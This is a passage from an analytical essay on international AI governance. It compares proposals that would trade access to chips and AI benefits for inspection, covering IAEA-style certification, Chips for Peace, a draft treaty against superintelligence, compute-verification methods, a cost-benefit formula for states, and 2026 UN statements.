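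The follower also gets a rather poor deal, because it receives older technology only until the leader reaches transformative AI, after which the leader owes it nothing. A country that could not plausibly join the race has little to bargain with except the risk that it might cause an accident by trying. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about the United States and China than about Brazil or Kenya.

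*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a benefit that is easier to give, knowledge about safety. If one state found a way to keep advanced AI under control and shared it, others would probably adopt it, and the offer would signal that the state did not want a race. A Cold War precedent is the sharing of technology with the Soviet Union to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety knowledge does not help a rival much to catch up, so a leading state can share it at little risk, but it is also a weak inducement for a government that wants chips.

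### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. A country would qualify if its own regulator held AI companies to international safety standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal is modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

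The import ban would give members leverage that nuclear suppliers lack, because a country outside the system could lose customers as well as technology. Members might also have to write the trade restrictions into their own laws to be certified. States could then stop enforcing the rules only by agreeing to do so together, whereas a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can ignore the guidelines on its own.

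Companies would deal mainly with their national regulator, so foreign inspectors would see fewer of their secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf. The organisation or a separate body would also help share safe AI technology.

The main weakness is that certification checks only the regulator, and a government with a secret AI project would hardly let its regulator report it. The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The import ban has become harder to apply since 2023. So many companies now use AI to write software and design products that a customs officer could rarely tell which model had contributed to a shipment, and a company in a certified country can download a model from an uncertified country.

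Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes this kind of organisation from an International AI Agency, which would monitor individual companies and computing clusters and might carry out inspections itself. It would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. Belfield thinks the agency could start small, because the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the Additional Protocol came more than thirty years after those safeguards.

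### Chips for Peace and the choice of benefits

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civil nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the agreement, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments:

- They would regulate advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
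- The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- Members would work together to keep dangerous AI, and the chips needed to build it, away from outsiders.

International experts would inspect or evaluate members, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe left open whether China could join.

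Recipients would help choose their benefits, which might include cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash. But O'Keefe warned that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. The choice of benefit therefore affects how well a condition can work. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into three groups.

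Resources for building AI, such as chips, data and trained staff, give the recipient the most independence but are the hardest to take back. Access to finished systems is easier to control, especially if people use a model over the internet and the developer keeps the weights. The supplier can then stop misuse, but can also cut the country off in a later dispute. Money is the most flexible benefit, but someone has to decide which governments or people receive it, and companies may have legal duties to their shareholders that limit what they can give.

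A supplier that wants to enforce a condition would therefore prefer to offer access to chips over the internet, while a cautious recipient would prefer chips in its own country. An obvious compromise is to deliver the chips in stages. Each shipment could follow a successful inspection, so a recipient that left early would keep only part of the total.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

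Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose much stricter terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. The halt might last decades. Their draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI and would permit specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

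The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would ban a new run of that size.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The American diffusion rule let a customer order about a hundred times as much computing power without an ordinary licence. The limit is this low because a 16-chip cluster running at half its theoretical speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Ten such clusters working together could get there in about five months if slow connections did not hold them back, so the draft counts chips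 networked to work together as one cluster. But one 16-chip cluster could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about two weeks. For runs not far above that threshold, the treaty would depend largely on people reporting what they did.

Better methods would also weaken the limits. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same result would take a twenty-seventh of the computation, and the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip. The draft therefore also restricts research. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This is feasible if at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, as Scher and colleagues estimate. The Additional Protocol is less intrusive because it requires states to declare some kinds of nuclear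 research but doesn't forbid any.

States that joined could keep supervised chips and use permitted AI, while those that stayed out would lose access to the chips and might face sanctions or harsher measures. This resembles a condition of supply, but it would apply to nearly all large-scale computing for AI, and the suppliers would try to stop countries from making their own chips.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement and approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, a mechanism borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because the council acts by consensus, the wording of Article III apparently allows either country to block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering. That may satisfy the United States and China, but other members would have to accept inspections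 without a vote on them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they suggest working toward the treaty in stages. The proposals described so far compare as follows.

| Proposal | What states would receive | What they would accept | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The IAEA Solution* | The leader's older discoveries | No race for transformative AI | The two rivals, as far as they can |
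| Certified countries | Trade with members, chips, safe AI technology | International standards in national law | An international body that reviews national regulators |
| Chips for Peace | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | Safety rules at home and export controls on outsiders | International experts, other members and national intelligence agencies |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Supervised chips and existing AI | Limits on training, chips and research | A technical body, with the United States and China also checking for themselves |

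*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, mentions another inducement, a joint international laboratory in which members would pool money and talent. This might suit governments that want to help build AI as well as receive it. It would also concentrate advanced work where all members could watch it.

### AI counterparts of the protocol's tools

All of these proposals except Stafford and Trager's model depend on a way to tell whether states keep their promises. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the checks and penalties in eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. Many measures recur across the proposals, and several correspond fairly closely to parts of the Additional Protocol.

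| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wider declaration | A register of chips, data centres and suppliers' sales | Chips that companies sold before the register began |
| Cameras and seals at declared sites | Cameras, guarded entrances and monitoring of network traffic | Cameras cannot show what a chip is computing |
| Complementary access | Short-notice visits to suspected data centres | Inspectors need to know where to look |
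| Environmental sampling | Power use and waste heat | Permitted data centres also use power and produce heat |
| Managed access | Devices that release only a verified statement about the work | Both sides must trust the device |

**Declarations.** New chips are easier to track than those already in use. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so an agency could compare a factory's sales with its customers' declarations, much as the IAEA compares reports from exporters and importers. To find chips already in use, Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers. They argue that a voluntary register would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

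*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the fences and entrances of declared data centres as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation. Data centres already have security cameras, so inspectors would need either access to the footage or their own cameras. This monitoring would show whether anyone had added or removed chips.

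Monitoring what the chips do is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and processes it in a way both sides can trust. Verifiers could use the resulting evidence to check whether the operator described the work truthfully. The design does not address undeclared clusters.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that chips could produce logs automatically, which an IAEA-style body would check in scheduled reviews. The body would respond to any problems with increasingly severe measures. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governments to use. These include meters on chips, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules, enforcement by the hardware, and ways to verify work without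 exposing private data. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors visiting facilities in person.

**Visits to undeclared sites.** Inspectors would need a lead, as they do under the protocol. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for leads in satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media and documents from companies that supply data centres with specialised components. Inspectors could also check known data centres for hidden rooms. The paper concedes that a site would be hard to find with these methods if it were under water, or otherwise well hidden and very secretive.

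*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes energy monitoring to flag unauthorised training. This could help enforce a limit on very large clusters, but it would be almost useless for the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need some 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, which would attract no attention in an office building.

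Even at a large site, power use is only a rough guide to computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some checks become difficult when a data centre mixes AI chips with other chips, or new chips with older, less efficient ones. Many ordinary data centres probably have such a mix.

**Protection of model weights.** Giving inspectors access creates a risk that model weights will be stolen. A stolen copy can be very valuable and cannot be recovered, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. Trager and colleagues warned that states might try to use an inspection body to obtain a leading company's technology. Scher and colleagues also list leaks among the drawbacks of their treaty. Monitoring the traffic out of a data centre would help, because the weights are large files that would have to pass through it.

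*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an arrangement close to managed access, in which devices attached to the chips would record the work inside a data centre with no outside connection. Only a short, verified statement would leave the building, for example that a training run had followed agreed rules. This might make inspection acceptable even at a military site. But the other government would have to trust the devices, and the devices could not reveal anything about data centres that lacked them.

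Reasonable tools thus exist for large, declared data centres, but small or hidden clusters remain a serious problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing better methods could guide people who want to evade the rules, but judges this risk small compared with the benefit of giving negotiators something concrete to discuss.

### When permitted and forbidden training look alike

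The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Scher and colleagues propose first determining which of the two a cluster is doing, at first by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. The difference is often detectable because chips that train a large model together exchange data in heavy, regular patterns. But in one common training method, a model produces thousands of answers and is then adjusted to favour the better ones. The cluster spends much of that time generating answers, which is the same work it would do to serve ordinary customers.

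The size of a training run can also mislead inspectors. A run of 5 × 10²³ operations may be a complete, permitted project or one fifth of a forbidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁴. To tell which, an inspector must know where the starting model came from and what happens to the result. This requires trustworthy records from every site that worked on the model, including any in other countries.

The purpose of a training run is even harder to establish, since medical and weapons research can use the same chips and similar methods. The draft treaty avoids some of this difficulty by limiting the size and methods of training, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would check medium-sized runs against a list of approved techniques. These limits are easier to verify than a rule about intentions, but they would stop some harmless work.

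To show that their work is permitted, operators could keep complete logs and let inspectors repeat parts of the computation. They would lose some time and privacy, but anyone hiding forbidden work would have to falsify the logs consistently or use chips that inspectors did not know about.

### When would a state accept?

A simple formula helps to separate the reasons a government might have for refusing such an exchange. Suppose it accepts inspection if

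p(B − A) > C

Here B is the value of the promised benefit, A is the value of the best alternative, and p is the chance that the supplier delivers. C is the harm from exposure, including lost secrets, the expense of hosting inspectors and any loss of independence. The government bears C whether or not the supplier delivers. It gets B if the supplier delivers and A if not.

Let B be 100 and C be 40, which are invented numbers. The table gives p(B − A) for different values of A and p. The government accepts when the result is above 40.

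| Chance of delivery (p) | A = 10 | A = 30 | A = 50 | A = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81, accepts | 63, accepts | 45, accepts | 27, refuses |
| 0.7 | 63, accepts | 49, accepts | 35, refuses | 21, refuses |
| 0.5 | 45, accepts | 35, refuses | 25, refuses | 15, refuses |

With a poor alternative (A = 10), the government accepts even if it sees only a 50 per cent chance that the supplier will keep its promise. With an alternative worth 50, it needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the supplier will deliver. With an alternative worth 70, it refuses even a guaranteed benefit, because the extra 30 is less than what it would lose through exposure.

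The alternative may be improving on its own. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit sharing could be redundant if AI spreads through the market. When they wrote, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of average monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. This was a real obstacle, but prices were falling fast. A government content with downloadable models has a high A and little reason to let in inspectors.

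There is also good reason to doubt that the promised benefits would be delivered. Dennis and colleagues compare promises of AI benefits with promises of foreign aid. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. A future AI agreement might be more reliable, particularly if suppliers sent chips before the most intrusive inspections began. But early delivery would worry suppliers, because they would have less leverage over a recipient that changed its mind.

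A supplier can also make acceptance more likely by making the alternative worse. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. In the table, this moves the recipient to the left without giving it anything new. This has the same effect in the formula as a more generous offer, but the recipient is unlikely to see it that way and may look harder for another supplier.

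The formula assumes that a recipient can return to its alternative if the deal fails, which is too optimistic in some cases. The diffusion rule, for example, would have required approved companies to end their dependence on Chinese AI chips. A recipient that has given up its alternative may have nothing left if the supplier breaks its promise. The condition for accepting then becomes pB − A > C. With p at 0.7 and A at 30, the left side falls from 49 to 40, which only equals C, so the government no longer gains by accepting. Dennis and colleagues raise a similar concern about countries that plan their public services around foreign AI and then lose access to it.

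Several other things are missing from the formula:

- A state may gain security because its rivals accept inspection too. This could matter more than chips to the United States or China, though a small country might hope to enjoy the added safety without joining.
- The people who gain and the people who lose are often different. A finance ministry may want data centres while the intelligence service worries about inspectors.
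- Secrets are lost at once and for good, while benefits may arrive over many years.
- A government may refuse terms that its rivals do not have to accept, even when it would profit from them.
- One concession can lead to demands for another, so the true cost may be higher than the cost of the first inspection.

A government would also find it hard to estimate most of these quantities, but the formula can still help show what a particular offer would change. For example, offering more chips raises B but doesn't address a government's main objection if that objection is that the supplier might cut off access.

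### What governments say about access and oversight

No treaty yet gives states a right to AI comparable to the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not promise access to chips or models. The preamble to the draft superintelligence treaty mentions "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but preambles help to interpret a treaty and do not normally create rights. Article I of the draft lets members carry out supervised activities that non-members may not, but this is closer to a licence than to an inalienable right.

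A country that wants AI chips therefore has no treaty it can cite to accuse a supplier of breaking a promise. Suppliers can freely add conditions or remove the benefits, which lowers p. The governments that would mostly be recipients have instead tried to establish principles in political statements.

China has been the most active in promoting shared AI benefits. Dennis and colleagues note that its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles, with support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. The initiative also said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. This statement is perhaps the closest thing to Article IV in the AI field, although it is not binding. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which called for a "non-discriminatory"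 business environment. It passed without a vote, so the United States accepted it, as did the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries.

China has an interest in this language because the most important restrictions on AI chips are aimed at China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that China's rivalry with the United States strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. Either country may expect loyalty in return for the benefits it offers, whether or not it also requires inspections.

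Brazil and India have made similar claims through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. In June 2023 its members called for an effective global framework on AI, as Trager and colleagues recorded. At a summit hosted by Brazil in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules, and defended each country's right to benefit from AI and to regulate it at home. This position would be hard to reconcile with a council of two that decides whom to inspect, though it does not rule out international inspection.

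The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has put more weight on oversight. In September 2026 he warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

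Guterres gave the Security Council more detail the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also said companies building AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. In the reported remarks, he did not propose inspections of data centres or say who would verify the risks.

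EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the UN chief has also addressed fairness, arguing that countries differ in their ability to handle AI's dangers and that those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. Promising them a voice is more modest than promising them access to the technology, and the United Nations can offer it without owning any chips.

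The Barbados summit also discussed access to AI. Its host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, businesses and charities, to give countries a basic level of computing power. Nobody is reported to have suggested that countries accept inspection in return.

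Regional pools would be fairly easy to inspect, because the chips would be in a few known places and several governments would already share control of them. They might also be harder for a supplier to cut off, since doing so over a dispute with one member would also hurt its neighbours. But a basic level of computing power is far less than a government needs to train advanced models, so a country that wanted to train them would still have to deal with the main suppliers.

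So far, governments have kept access to AI largely separate from oversight of it, which makes both easier to support. The oversight Guterres wants would fall mainly on the companies that build the most advanced AI, most of which are in the United States and China, so other governments can endorse it with little effect on themselves. They would face a harder decision if the framework required them to open their own data centres to inspection in exchange for chips.
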